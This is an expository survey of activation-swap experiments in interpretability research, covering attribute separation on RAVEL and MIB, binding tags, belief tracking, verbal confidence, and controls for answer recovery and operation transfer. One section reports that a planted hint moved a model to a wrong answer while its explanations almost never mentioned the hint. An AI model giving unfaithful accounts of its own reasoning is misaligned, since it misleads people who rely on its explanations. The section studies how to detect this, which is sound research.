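The scores on Llama2-7B are now mainly of historical interest. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on newer models and includes part of RAVEL, using only the country, continent and language of cities. For each attribute, half of the base prompts are about that attribute and half are about another one. The score is IIA over both halves, so a swap with no effect again gets about 50 per cent. DAS trains on the same mixture here, which makes it similar to the multi-task version.

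A public competition later in 2025 used the same tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two new variants of DAS, both from one team. One passes the features through a non-linear function, and the other also adds a small network during training. The table gives the score at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
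|---|---|---|---|
| whole state | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| individual neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS directions | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS variant with a non-linear function | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS variant with a small network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

Mueller and colleagues interpret their results as general evidence that the attributes can be separated, though the evidence is weaker for the Llama model. The country score of 64 per cent is far from a clean separation. Half of the swaps should leave the answer alone, so if all of those succeeded, changing the country in only 28 per cent of the others would be enough to produce that score. Mueller and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers had hoped would correspond to single concepts, did no better than individual neurons.

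The newer variants raise the country score by about 15 points, but the gain is harder to interpret. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may itself compute the variable, as a powerful probe can, and they call for more controls.

MIB also tests variables unrelated to cities. In multiple-choice questions, the proposed high-level model finds the position of the right option and then gives its letter. If the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source, and the two questions use different letters, swapping the position should produce the letter of the base question's fourth option. DAS reached 91 per cent at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and 93 and 100 per cent in two smaller models. Swapping the whole state reached 99 or 100 per cent for the answer letter, but this is less impressive because replacing the final state copies the source's answer.

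The results for addition were much weaker. When we add 17 and 25, we carry a one from the units to the tens. If the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS reached 65 per cent at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, and no method did better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carry, or may represent it non-linearly.

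The 2026 results on cities are mixed. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports scores of up to 63 per cent for the country attribute in Llama-3.1 8B with a method that divides activation space into regions, close to the 64 per cent for DAS in MIB. In the last eight layers, the paper's scores for individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features were between 50 and 52 per cent, about what a swap with no effect would get.

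The language directions that Li and colleagues sorted into buckets also came from a task based on RAVEL. The directions' low overall score suggests that part of the difficulty may be finding the language, as well as separating it from the country. Multi-task DAS had a similar problem on Llama2-7B. With new prompts, it changed the language in only 20 per cent of the relevant swaps, while its isolation score was 90.

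*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) extends the two scores from entities and their attributes to ontology axioms, which are formal statements about how classes of things are related. It first averages the results for each prompt template, so a template with many examples doesn't dominate the score.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, remove the need to supply the correct answer for every swap. The researcher lists the possible answers and writes a rule for how they should change. The target probabilities then come from the model's own unaltered runs:

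target = γ · q_source + (1 − γ) · q_base

Here q_source and q_base are the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers in the two runs. For a swap of the continent, γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the continent, and the target is the source's answer. If the base prompt asks about the language, γ is 0 and the target is the base's answer. On MIB's tasks, Muratore and Mathis report results about as good as those of supervised training that uses the same amount of data and computation.

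The rule also makes the assumption about dependence explicit. A researcher who expects the continent to change with the country can set γ to 1 for questions about both the country and the continent when swapping the country. Training would then reward the change from "Europe" to "Asia" that RAVEL counts as a failure.

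## Who has which object: swaps that show a tag is being used, not the content

RAVEL's questions are about facts a model learned in training, such as which country Paris is in. A prompt can also give new facts, such as which of two people lives in which city. The model then has to keep track of the pairs in its activations, because its weights contain nothing about these people. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used swaps to study how models do this. In most of its tests, the activations for a person and for the place paired with them carried matching tags, and neither contained the other's content.

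### Two people and two places

Their main test prompt begins "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and goes on to place Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where one of them lives, so the right answer for Alice is Paris. It could store the pairs in several ways:

- Alice's state contains France.
- The state at "France" contains Alice.
- Both states carry a tag that means something like "pair 1" and contains neither name. Feng and Steinhardt call this tag a binding ID.

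A model that reads from left to right can't store France at "Alice" in this prompt, because "France" comes later. Another of their tasks reverses the order, which makes the first hypothesis possible. Its prompts have the form "The square is green", and the question asks which shape is green.

Suppose the source prompt is about Carol in Japan and Dave in Peru. Feng and Steinhardt copied the states for a chosen word from all layers at once into the base run. They left the states at the other words of the two statements unchanged, so the swap could affect only how the model processed the question and the answer. The table applies their results for LLaMA-30b, one of Meta's 2023 models, to this example. "None" means no place should stand out as the answer.

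| Swap in the first sentence | Person in the question | Person's state contains the place | Place's state contains the person | Matching tags | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" for "France" | Alice | Paris | none | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| "Carol" for "Alice" | Carol | Tokyo | none | Paris | Paris |
| both | Carol | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| both | Alice | none | none | none | none |

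Only the tag hypothesis matches every row. Feng and Steinhardt call the property behind these results factorizability, which means that replacing one state has the same effect as writing the other name or country at that place in the prompt.

The double swap can't separate the three hypotheses, because they all predict that the model will now place Carol in Tokyo. An experimenter who ran only that swap could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had moved a stored fact that Carol lives in Japan. The single swaps do separate the hypotheses. After the first one, the model places Alice in Tokyo, although the source prompt never mentioned her. The state at "Japan" therefore supplied a country but no fact about Alice, and something else linked that country to her.

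### Moving a state without changing it

The model might make that link by position in the text rather than by a tag in the state. Both single swaps put the new state where the old one was, so the model could match the first name with the first country.

The models in these tests allow a direct check because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each token's attention queries and keys at every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Changing the angle makes a state appear to be elsewhere in the text without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the states of the two names until they had exchanged positions, then did the same with the two countries.

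If the model relied on position, these exchanges should have reversed the answers. Exchanging the names changed almost nothing. Exchanging the countries only made whichever one seemed to come later slightly more likely for both people. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias towards later text and correct for it by subtracting each answer's median log-probability, a correction that uses no information about who lives where.

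They call this result position independence. It rules out apparent position as the main link, but a tag could still record the order in which the model read the pairs.

### Exchanging only the tags

To edit the tags directly, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that a state is the sum of a part for the content and a part for the tag:

state at the place in pair k = f(place) + b(k)

They estimated b(2) − b(1) by subtracting the first place's state from the second place's state and averaging over 500 samples. The countries vary from prompt to prompt, so their contributions should roughly cancel. For example, suppose France contributes 10 to a state, Thailand contributes 20, and the first and second tags contribute 1 and 2. The two states in the base prompt are then 11 and 22, and the average difference over many prompts is 1. Adding 1 to the first state and subtracting 1 from the second gives 12 and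 21, so France now carries the second tag and Thailand the first. The answer for Alice should change to Bangkok.

If the place's state contained the person's name instead, the averaging would cancel the names too. Adding the difference should then not lead the model to connect Alice with Thailand.

The table shows the percentage of the time that LLaMA-30b still preferred the original answer. The last two columns give the results for random vectors of the same length.

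| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random | Second person, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 100 | | |
| places | 0 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
| names | 0 | 1 | 98 | 100 |
| both | 97 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The measure compares only the two places in the prompt, so a score near zero means that the model nearly always preferred the other person's place, while guessing would score 50. The last row shows the result of making both exchanges, which should cancel out. If the edits had only damaged the states, making both would not have restored the original answers. The edited states can still differ from those that ordinary text produces, because they are made by adding an average difference.

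The tags also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences estimated on another task.

| Where the tag differences came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the same task | 88% |
| prompts that list all the names before the countries | 87% |
| people and the foods they like | 80% |
| coloured shapes | 71% |
| people and their biographies | 47% |
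| no differences added | 30% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. Tags from the food and shape tasks can't contain anything about countries, yet they restored most of the accuracy.

The effect also held when the question required a further step of reasoning. In a test on LLaMA-65b, the prompt also stated that the person living in Paris likes one colour and the person living in Edinburgh another, then asked which colour one of the named people likes. Exchanging either set of tags alone lowered accuracy from 73–79 per cent to 24–28 per cent, and exchanging both brought it back to 71–77 per cent. Similar edits worked on most of the tasks tested, and worked more reliably in larger LLaMA and Pythia models.

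### Multiple-choice labels

On one task, however, the state did contain the content. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, two labelled options followed by a film review to classify. In the base prompt, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive". The source prompt kept the words in the same order but swapped the letters.

The swap copied only the activations at the end of each line, on the last piece of the option word and the space after it. These tokens were identical in the two prompts. Under the tag hypothesis, the swap should have changed nothing, because the option words and their tags were the same. But the model switched almost completely to the source prompt's letters. The state at "Negative" must have contained its letter, an arrangement Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

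### A pointer and the word it points to

A model can also use a tag to locate an answer before retrieving it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used swaps at the last token of a prompt to distinguish the tag from the answer. Their main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

In the base story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. If the last token's state in the source story already holds the answer, swapping it into the base story should produce "tea". If it holds a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer".

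Both outcomes occurred. Swaps in layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", and swaps after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 test cases. "Beer" is neither run's own answer, so copying the source's answer can't explain it. An experimenter who counted only the source's answer would have found no effect in layers 34 to 52 and could have concluded that the model didn't use the last token's state there.

Prakash and colleagues got a similar result with unrelated stories from BigToM, an existing benchmark. The source's answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two possibilities in the source story, and the base's answer was "almond milk", the second of two in the base story. Swapping the last token's state in layers 33 to 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the first possibility in the base story, so the state transferred only which possibility to choose. They call this evidence preliminary because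 they could not repeat all their tests on this benchmark.

To look for order tags in the drinks' own states, they used a source with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the state at "beer" in the base with the state at "beer" in the source, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed the same, so transferring their content should have left the answer as "coffee". In layers 33 to 38, the answer usually became "beer", as expected if each drink now carried the other's tags.

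An ordinary swap can fail to reveal the tags for people and objects because the tags exist in two copies. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model forms a tag at a person's name, then copies it to the state of that person's drink, as an address, and to the question, as a pointer. The model finds the drink by matching the two copies. Swapping at the names and objects in the story changes both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When they repeated this swap but held the drinks' states fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

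The same problem arose with stories that specify whether one character can see the other's actions. In the base story the character could not see them, so the answer was "unknown", while in the source story the character could. Swapping activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were swapped together. Testing one site at a time would have suggested that the model stopped using the information in those layers.

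### Twenty groups instead of two

In a story with two drinks, a pointer can only mean "first" or "second". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested up to 20 groups of associated words and found that order alone often failed to identify the right group. They designed their source prompts so that each of three possible ways of finding the answer would give a different result.

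| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The experiment swapped the state at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the state points to the second pair (the positional mechanism), the answer should be "jam". If it holds the name Ann (the lexical mechanism), the model should look up Ann in the base and answer "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie" (the reflexive mechanism), the answer should be "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

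In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so correct answers can't show which one the model uses. In Gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for most of the answers when the source's question was about the first or last group, but only about 20 per cent when it was about a middle group. Many of the other answers for middle groups came from neighbouring groups, as if the pointer were imprecise, and the rest mostly followed one of the other two mechanisms.

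The model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last word in its group, as "tea" is in "Tim loves tea". It relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first word, as "Tim" is for the question "Who loves tea?" In that case, the model can't find "Tim" by looking for a state that contains "tea", because "tea" comes later and so can't be in the state at "Tim".

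The reflexive prediction, "pie", was also the source's own answer, so the swap could have carried over the answer itself rather than a pointer. To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the source's answer with a word that did not occur in the base, such as "cod". A swap at the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, as we would expect if the state held a pointer to a word missing from the base. One layer later, the swap did produce "cod". The model could therefore give an answer missing from its prompt, so the earlier state must have held something other than the finished answer.

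They combined the mechanisms in a small model that gives each group i a score:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · 1[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. Each bracket is 1 for the selected group and 0 for all others. They fitted the weights and the width to averaged results from swaps in Gemma-2-2b-it, then tested the fitted model on held-out combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R.

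The combined model's average similarity to Gemma's output was 0.95, where 1 means identical probability distributions. A model that put all the probability on the positional group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Much of the gap between the two models came from using a sharp peak, which can't represent a blurred pointer. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word in the group the question asked for, but the best fit still needed the other mechanisms.

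In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the positional explanation worked at the ends and failed in the middle. This fits the earlier result from Li, Tan and colleagues, whose position hypothesis worked in Gemma for the first three statements and the last. GPT-2 likewise combines name and position signals when it has to tell two people apart.

The single-tag account still fits Feng and Steinhardt's main results because, with only two pairs, each pair is either first or last. In longer lists, an order tag is often too imprecise to select one group. The lexical mechanism then uses content, much as in the second hypothesis about Alice and France.

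### Tags in networks trained from scratch

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to see when such tags develop. One task used arbitrary tokens in prompts of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". At the final token, they subtracted the average state for questions about the queried pair and added the average for questions about the other pair. They estimated these averages from half of the names and tested them on the rest. The answer always switched to the other pair's attribute, both in a transformer and in a network without attention.

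Another swap separated the tag from the answer. The source was "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", and the base was "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both is "friendly", so transferring the source's answer would change nothing. Transferring the tag for the first pair should give "tall", because the first pair in the base is "Bob tall". Two attention heads in the first layer pushed the output toward "tall".

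The training data strongly affected how often exchanging the tags switched the answer. The rate was nearly 100 per cent for larger vocabularies but only 23 per cent for a vocabulary of five tokens. It also fell to 44 per cent when each token appeared only as a name or only as an attribute during training. This second result is harder to interpret because the test reversed those roles, and a network that could no longer do the task would also have failed to switch.

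In a separate task, Li and Webb gave networks an example such as "X Y X" or "X Y Y" and had them complete two new tokens by the same rule. They then added the average difference between the states for the two rules and counted how often the network followed the other rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this worked 5 per cent of the time in networks trained on two rules and 95 per cent in networks trained on ten. They took both measurements when the networks first reached about 95 per cent accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

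Prompts in the pair task always have five tokens, and the first pair's attribute is always the second token. An average state for "first pair" could therefore encode "copy the second token" rather than a tag on the pair. Adding a varying number of filler tokens between the pairs would distinguish these explanations.

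## Swaps between unrelated questions: confidence, explanations and recovered answers

The swaps that revealed tags for people and places mostly used prompts built from one template, so base and source differed in few respects. When base and source are unrelated questions, the source's state also brings in a different topic, names and answer, any of which could change the output. The experimenter then needs control sources to measure how much of the change comes from these differences. Four studies from 2026 depend on such controls. A claim about stated confidence held up under these controls, but claims about explanations, recovered answers and attention heads became much weaker.

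### High and low confidence in a two-by-two design

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a language model can reply with a number or a phrase such as "Highly likely". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when the model computes this confidence. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the line break, the model has not yet processed the request for a rating. If its state there already affects the rating, it must have evaluated the answer without being asked to.

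The experimenters replaced the residual-stream state at the line break with the state from the same place in a prompt about a different question. They classed questions as high confidence if Gemma's unaltered rating was in the top three steps, and as low confidence if it was in the bottom three. They paired high and low bases with high and low sources. The table uses invented ratings between 0 and 1 to show how to read such a design.

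| Base | Source | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| high | low | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| low | low | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| low | high | 0.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

A swap between two high-confidence questions might put the state from a question about a river into a prompt about a hare's nest. This changes the topic and the answer but hardly changes the level of confidence, so any change in the rating must come mostly from the foreign content or its mismatch with the rest of the prompt. The high-to-high and low-to-low swaps therefore measure this disturbance. In the invented example, disturbance lowers the high ratings by 0.05 and a low-confidence source lowers them by 0.25, so 0.20 of the latter drop is due to the source's lower confidence. For the low-confidence bases, the same subtraction leaves a rise of 0.15.

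Kumaran and colleagues used the same 400 high-confidence bases with both kinds of source, and the same 400 low-confidence bases with both, so the subtraction isn't affected by differences between bases. They also matched sources to bases by the length of the question and the answer, so a difference in length can't explain the result. However, Gemma had given only 221 low ratings, and they drew the 400 low-confidence bases from these with replacement. The low-confidence results therefore rest on at most 221 different questions and are less precise than results from 400 different questions would be.

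Low-confidence sources lowered the ratings of high-confidence bases, and high-confidence sources raised the ratings of low-confidence ones, in both cases by more than the disturbance. The effects were largest at layer 26 of 62. The same pattern appeared in later layers at the colon where Gemma gives its rating. Swaps at the token just after the line break had no such effect, even though probes could read the confidence there too, so the model did not use the confidence information from that position.

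Kumaran and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in graphs, but they give figures for a related experiment on 200 high-confidence trials. They replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the ratings to the lowest step, and then restored the original state at one position. At layer 25, restoring the state at the line break recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered essentially none (−1.4 per cent). The state at the line break accounts for part of the rating, and other positions or layers must supply the rest.

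The subtraction assumes that both kinds of source disturb the model equally. They might not, since a question that Gemma finds hard may also differ more from the high-confidence bases. If a stronger disturbance pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, it would lower high ratings and raise low ones, just as a transfer of confidence would. Another of their experiments makes this explanation unlikely. They computed the average difference between high- and low-confidence states, then added it to or subtracted it from the state at the line break in 200 trials with an average rating of 0.55. Adding it raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them. A general pull towards the middle would not produce opposite effects on the same trials.

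It is harder to tell whether the state holds a finished judgement of confidence or only information that later layers use to form one. Gemma may be more confident about geography than about sport, for example. If later layers use the topic to set the rating, a state that carried only the topic could shift it. The same-confidence swaps don't exclude this, because the topics of high-confidence questions may have something in common. BERT's representation of word relations had a similar ambiguity, since swapping two nouns together also transfers the relation between them. Using sources on the same topic as the base but with a different level of confidence would help separate topic from confidence. Kumaran and colleagues do show that the state carries information about confidence beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10 per cent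 of the variance in the ratings, and adding the state at the line break explained a further 38 per cent.

The swap gave similar results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with 200 questions per condition, and for Gemma on mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Gemma rated most of its answers highly. High-confidence sources tended to raise its low ratings there, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the estimate was too imprecise to support or contradict the claim.

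### Two hints that moved an explanation equally

In the confidence experiment, the sources with the opposite level of confidence moved the ratings further than the controls did. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. It reports a case in which the source of interest and its control had almost exactly the same effect.

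The cause was a hint planted at the start of each multiple-choice question: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was a wrong option. The hint made Qwen3-1.7B choose X 68 percentage points more often. When the prompt then continued with "Why did you choose (X)? Because", fewer than 2 per cent of the model's explanations mentioned the hint. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint might still depend on it.

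To test this, Eftekharizadeh copied the states of selected components from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains. The measurement was the set of probabilities for the first token of the explanation:

movement = ⟨p\* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

Here p is the list of probabilities without a swap, p\* the list after the swap, and p′ the list when the hint in the text names a different wrong option. The list u holds the differences between the log-probabilities under the two hints, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A movement of 0 means no shift towards the other hint, and 1 means a shift as large as rewriting the hint would cause.

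In the first version of the test, a source with the original hint gave a movement of 0.194. This looks like good evidence that something about the hint had passed into the explanation. But a source whose hint named the other option gave 0.189. Eftekharizadeh splits such a pair of results into a generic part, which both sources share, and a specific part, which depends on the hint:

generic = ½ (0.189 + 0.194) = 0.1915

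specific = ½ (0.189 − 0.194) = −0.0025

Almost all of the swap's effect on the explanation was generic, meaning that it didn't depend on which option the source's hint named. If the swap had carried the hint's content, the source that named the other option should have moved the explanation further towards that option. Disturbance can't explain the specific part of the effect, because it affects both sources and cancels when one source's effect is subtracted from the other's.

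The generic effect came from misaligned text. The swap copied states by position, but removing the hint from one version had shifted all the later words, so states computed at the hint's words landed on words of the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same token length as the hint, which said that the expert had reached no conclusion. This rules out a mismatch in format, which comparing two hints can reveal but can't fix.

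After the correction, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to +0.022. The generic part was −0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.035. Eftekharizadeh describes this part as clearly nonzero in the main text, but the interval in the appendix includes zero. Another control used a hint recommending a nonexistent option. It produced a generic effect of −0.053, with an interval from −0.102 to −0.013, and no detectable specific effect. Evidently, a strange sentence can disturb the explanation without transferring any choice between options.

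The test used only 40 questions. Its interval rules out a difference near 0.19, but not one of 1 or 2 per cent of the effect of rewriting the hint. The swap could also fail to detect that the explanation uses the hint, because the hint was still in the text when the model explained its answer, and later tokens could attend to it directly whatever the swapped components held. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the test does not establish that the explanation uses the hint.

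### An effect that passed with a larger edit

Eftekharizadeh also tried a subspace swap, which met the preset criteria in one of four models. The experiment used other questions to estimate a direction for each change of hint, such as from option A to option C. It then replaced the state's component along that direction with its value under the other hint. In Llama-3.2-1B, over 335 questions, this gave a movement of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). That is about a two-thousandth of the effect of rewriting the hint, but larger than the effect of either control direction.

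One control direction came from the same fitting procedure, run after scrambling the labels for which option each hint named. This control rules out the possibility that the procedure finds influential directions regardless of what the labels mean. The other was a random direction that followed the typical variation of the states, which rules out only the possibility that any ordinary direction would work as well.

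The edits differed in size even though all the directions had length one, because the source and base states differ more along some directions than others. Edits along the scrambled directions were 36 to 39 per cent as large as those along the hint's direction, and edits along the random directions were 8 to 9 per cent as large. The scrambled directions had 16 to 23 per cent of the effect of the hint's direction. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, they would have had roughly half the effect with edits of equal size. Eftekharizadeh's criteria required the whole interval for the scrambled directions' share of the effect to lie below one half, so the result might well have failed with edits of equal size.

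The source also differed from the base in two ways. Its hint named another option instead of X, and therefore disagreed with the answer to be explained, which was always X. The model might respond to this disagreement rather than to the option named. Darade and Thorat avoided such problems in their arithmetic prompts by changing one input at a time. Here, one could compare two hints that name different options but both disagree with the answer.

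The control with scrambled labels mattered more in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the part of the state along the hint's direction produced a movement of 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), clearly more than removing random directions did. But removing the scrambled-label directions, with edits of about the same size, produced 61 to 76 per cent of that movement. If random directions had been the only control, the effect would have seemed specific to the hint.

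### Right answers from the wrong source

A swap can also restore a correct answer that misleading text has spoiled. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) used arithmetic word problems to test whether this recovery means that the swapped state carried the correct answer, or at least the reasoning that leads to it.

The base prompts surrounded each problem with distracting material, either a misleading riddle (the "puzzle" version) or worked examples with wrong answers (the "few-shot" version). Tai kept only problems that the model solved without this material and got wrong with it, so the recovery rate without a swap is zero by selection. The source was usually the same problem without the distraction. Tai copied the last token's state at one layer while the model was producing the first token of its answer, then let the model write the rest unaided.

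The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B with the riddle, at layer 26. The sources in the last three rows were run on a slightly different set, where the same-problem source recovered 19 of 31 answers.

| Source of the swapped state | Correct answers recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| the same problem | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42–76% |
| another problem | 13 of 30 (43%) | 27–61% |
| one fixed state for all problems | 17 of 31 (55%) | 38–71% |
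| random numbers with matched spread | 12 of 31 (39%) | 24–56% |
| zeros | 5 of 31 (16%) | 7–33% |

A state from another problem doesn't contain this problem's answer, so when swapping it in leads to the right answer, the model must have worked the answer out from the base prompt, which still contains the problem. The swap plausibly interrupts the riddle's influence at the start of the response, after which the model solves the problem as usual. Recovery therefore doesn't require copying the answer from the source state. However, the source state still has the general format of a state at the start of an ordinary solution, so this test can't rule out that the shared format matters.

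The same-problem source may still do somewhat better, since it recovered 60 per cent of answers and the other-problem source 43 per cent. But the difference is only five problems, which is too few to settle the matter. Even if the other-problem source succeeded only where the same-problem source did too, two equally good sources would produce five remaining successes all on the same side one time in 16. The comparison may also favour the same-problem source, because Tai had chosen layer 26 for giving that source its best results on these problems. With the layer fixed, the same-problem source recovered 47 per cent in a new test of 100 problems and 40 per cent in the main comparison with the controls, which also used 100.

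The random source has about the same spread of values as a real state but no meaningful content, so it tests whether a change of that size is enough. The zero source tests whether deleting the state is enough. A source from another layer of the same clean run has the right content, but in the form it takes elsewhere in the network. The next table gives the advantage of the same-problem source over each of these controls, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

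| Model and distraction | Problems | Over random | Over zeros | Over another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 100 | −2 (−15 to 11) | 20 (9 to 31) | 15 (3 to 27) |
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 100 | 3 (−7 to 12) | 14 (3 to 25) | −5 (−16 to 6) |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 100 | 18 (8 to 28) | 18 (8 to 28) | 58 (47 to 68) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong examples | 22 | 3 (−18 to 27) | 5 (−18 to 23) | 32 (14 to 50) |

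With the riddle, random numbers worked about as well as the clean state in both models, so most of the recovery doesn't require the clean state's content. Zeros did worse, so the size of the vector seems to matter. These results don't prove that the sources are equivalent. Tai had decided beforehand to call a case "identity-light" if the whole interval for the advantage over random lay below 25 points. Llama3-8B meets that criterion, with an interval that extends to 12 points. But the same-problem source recovered 45 per cent of the answers there, so more than a quarter of its successes could still depend on its content.

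The wrong examples gave a different result in Llama3-8B. The clean state recovered 70 per cent of the answers, while random numbers and zeros each recovered 52 per cent. The 18-point advantage is reasonably clear, though it comes from one random seed. Without the random and zero controls, all 70 points would have seemed to come from the content of the state. Tai did not report results here for a state taken from another problem, so the remaining 18 points could come from any realistic state at the start of a solution rather than from information about this problem.

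A control that does badly can also be misleading. In the same case, a state from another layer recovered only 12 per cent, far less than zeros did, so it must have done more harm than deleting the state. Perhaps its values were in a different form from those that later layers normally receive. The 58-point gap between the clean state and this control reflects the control's damage as well as any benefit from the clean state.

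The last row covers only 22 problems and provides little evidence either way. The interval for the clean state's advantage over random runs from a large disadvantage to a large benefit. Only the interval for the comparison with another layer excludes zero, and that comparison has the weakness just described.

### Addition, subtraction and the heads between them

Tai's sources differed from the base in the context around the problem. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether a swap can move an operation, such as addition, from one problem into another. The study tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on simple tasks with numbers, dates and times.

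One selected group of five heads in Qwen looked like a good candidate for carrying the operation in time arithmetic. Setting their outputs to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5, compared with a drop of at most 0.486 on the other kinds of task. Classifiers identified the kind of task from such heads with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy across Qwen's selected groups. Restoring the leading head's own activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage, while restoring them at the answer's tokens repaired only 6 per cent. The head therefore matters while the model processes the prompt.

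These results would fit a head that passes the operation, addition or subtraction, to later layers. Suppose the correct answer to the base prompt is 3:20, which is 20 minutes before 3:40, and the correct answer to the source prompt is 4:00, which is 20 minutes after it. If the head carries the operation, replacing its base activations with those from the source should move the model's answer from 3:20 towards 4:00. In Quirke's experiment, swaps from addition into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4.

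The controls test other reasons for such a rise.

| Control source | What it shares with the base | Alternative it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| same prompt | everything | the procedure itself changes the output |
| same computation | the operation, but not the wording | general context or shared format moves the output |
| same answer | the answer, but not the operation | material linked to the answer moves the output |
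| matched random | nothing | any change of this size would do |

The same-computation control was decisive for time arithmetic. Its source was also a subtraction question, so it had no addition to transfer, but it raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.338, slightly more than the addition source did. Other candidate answers and distractors in the same format also rose, so the swap made a range of time-like answers more probable without selecting the one that addition would give. Quirke concludes that the swap moved broad prompt context.

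The same-answer control swaps activations between prompts that have the same answer but require different operations, such as 20 minutes after 3:40 and 20 minutes before 4:20, which are both 4:00. If this swap moves the output about as much as the swap of interest, material linked to the answer could explain the effect without any transfer of the operation. Merin dealt with a related problem by projecting a copied token out of the swapped directions. Quirke keeps the head's whole activation and changes the source instead, which avoids removing directions that the operation might share with the copy.

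Quirke also required the swap to change the top answer. None of the tested heads both met this standard and beat the controls. The findings that the heads are necessary, that they carry readable information and that repair works within a single prompt still stand. But given the controls, the results do not support the further claim that a head's activation holds an operation that can be carried to another prompt.

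This negative result covers about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke does not give a complete set of intervals for the head swaps, so it is unclear whether 1.338 is really larger than 1.209, or whether some of the other comparisons include a small specific effect. The base's word for subtraction also remained in the prompt, where heads outside the selected group could still read it. A head could help choose the operation without being able to override the others.

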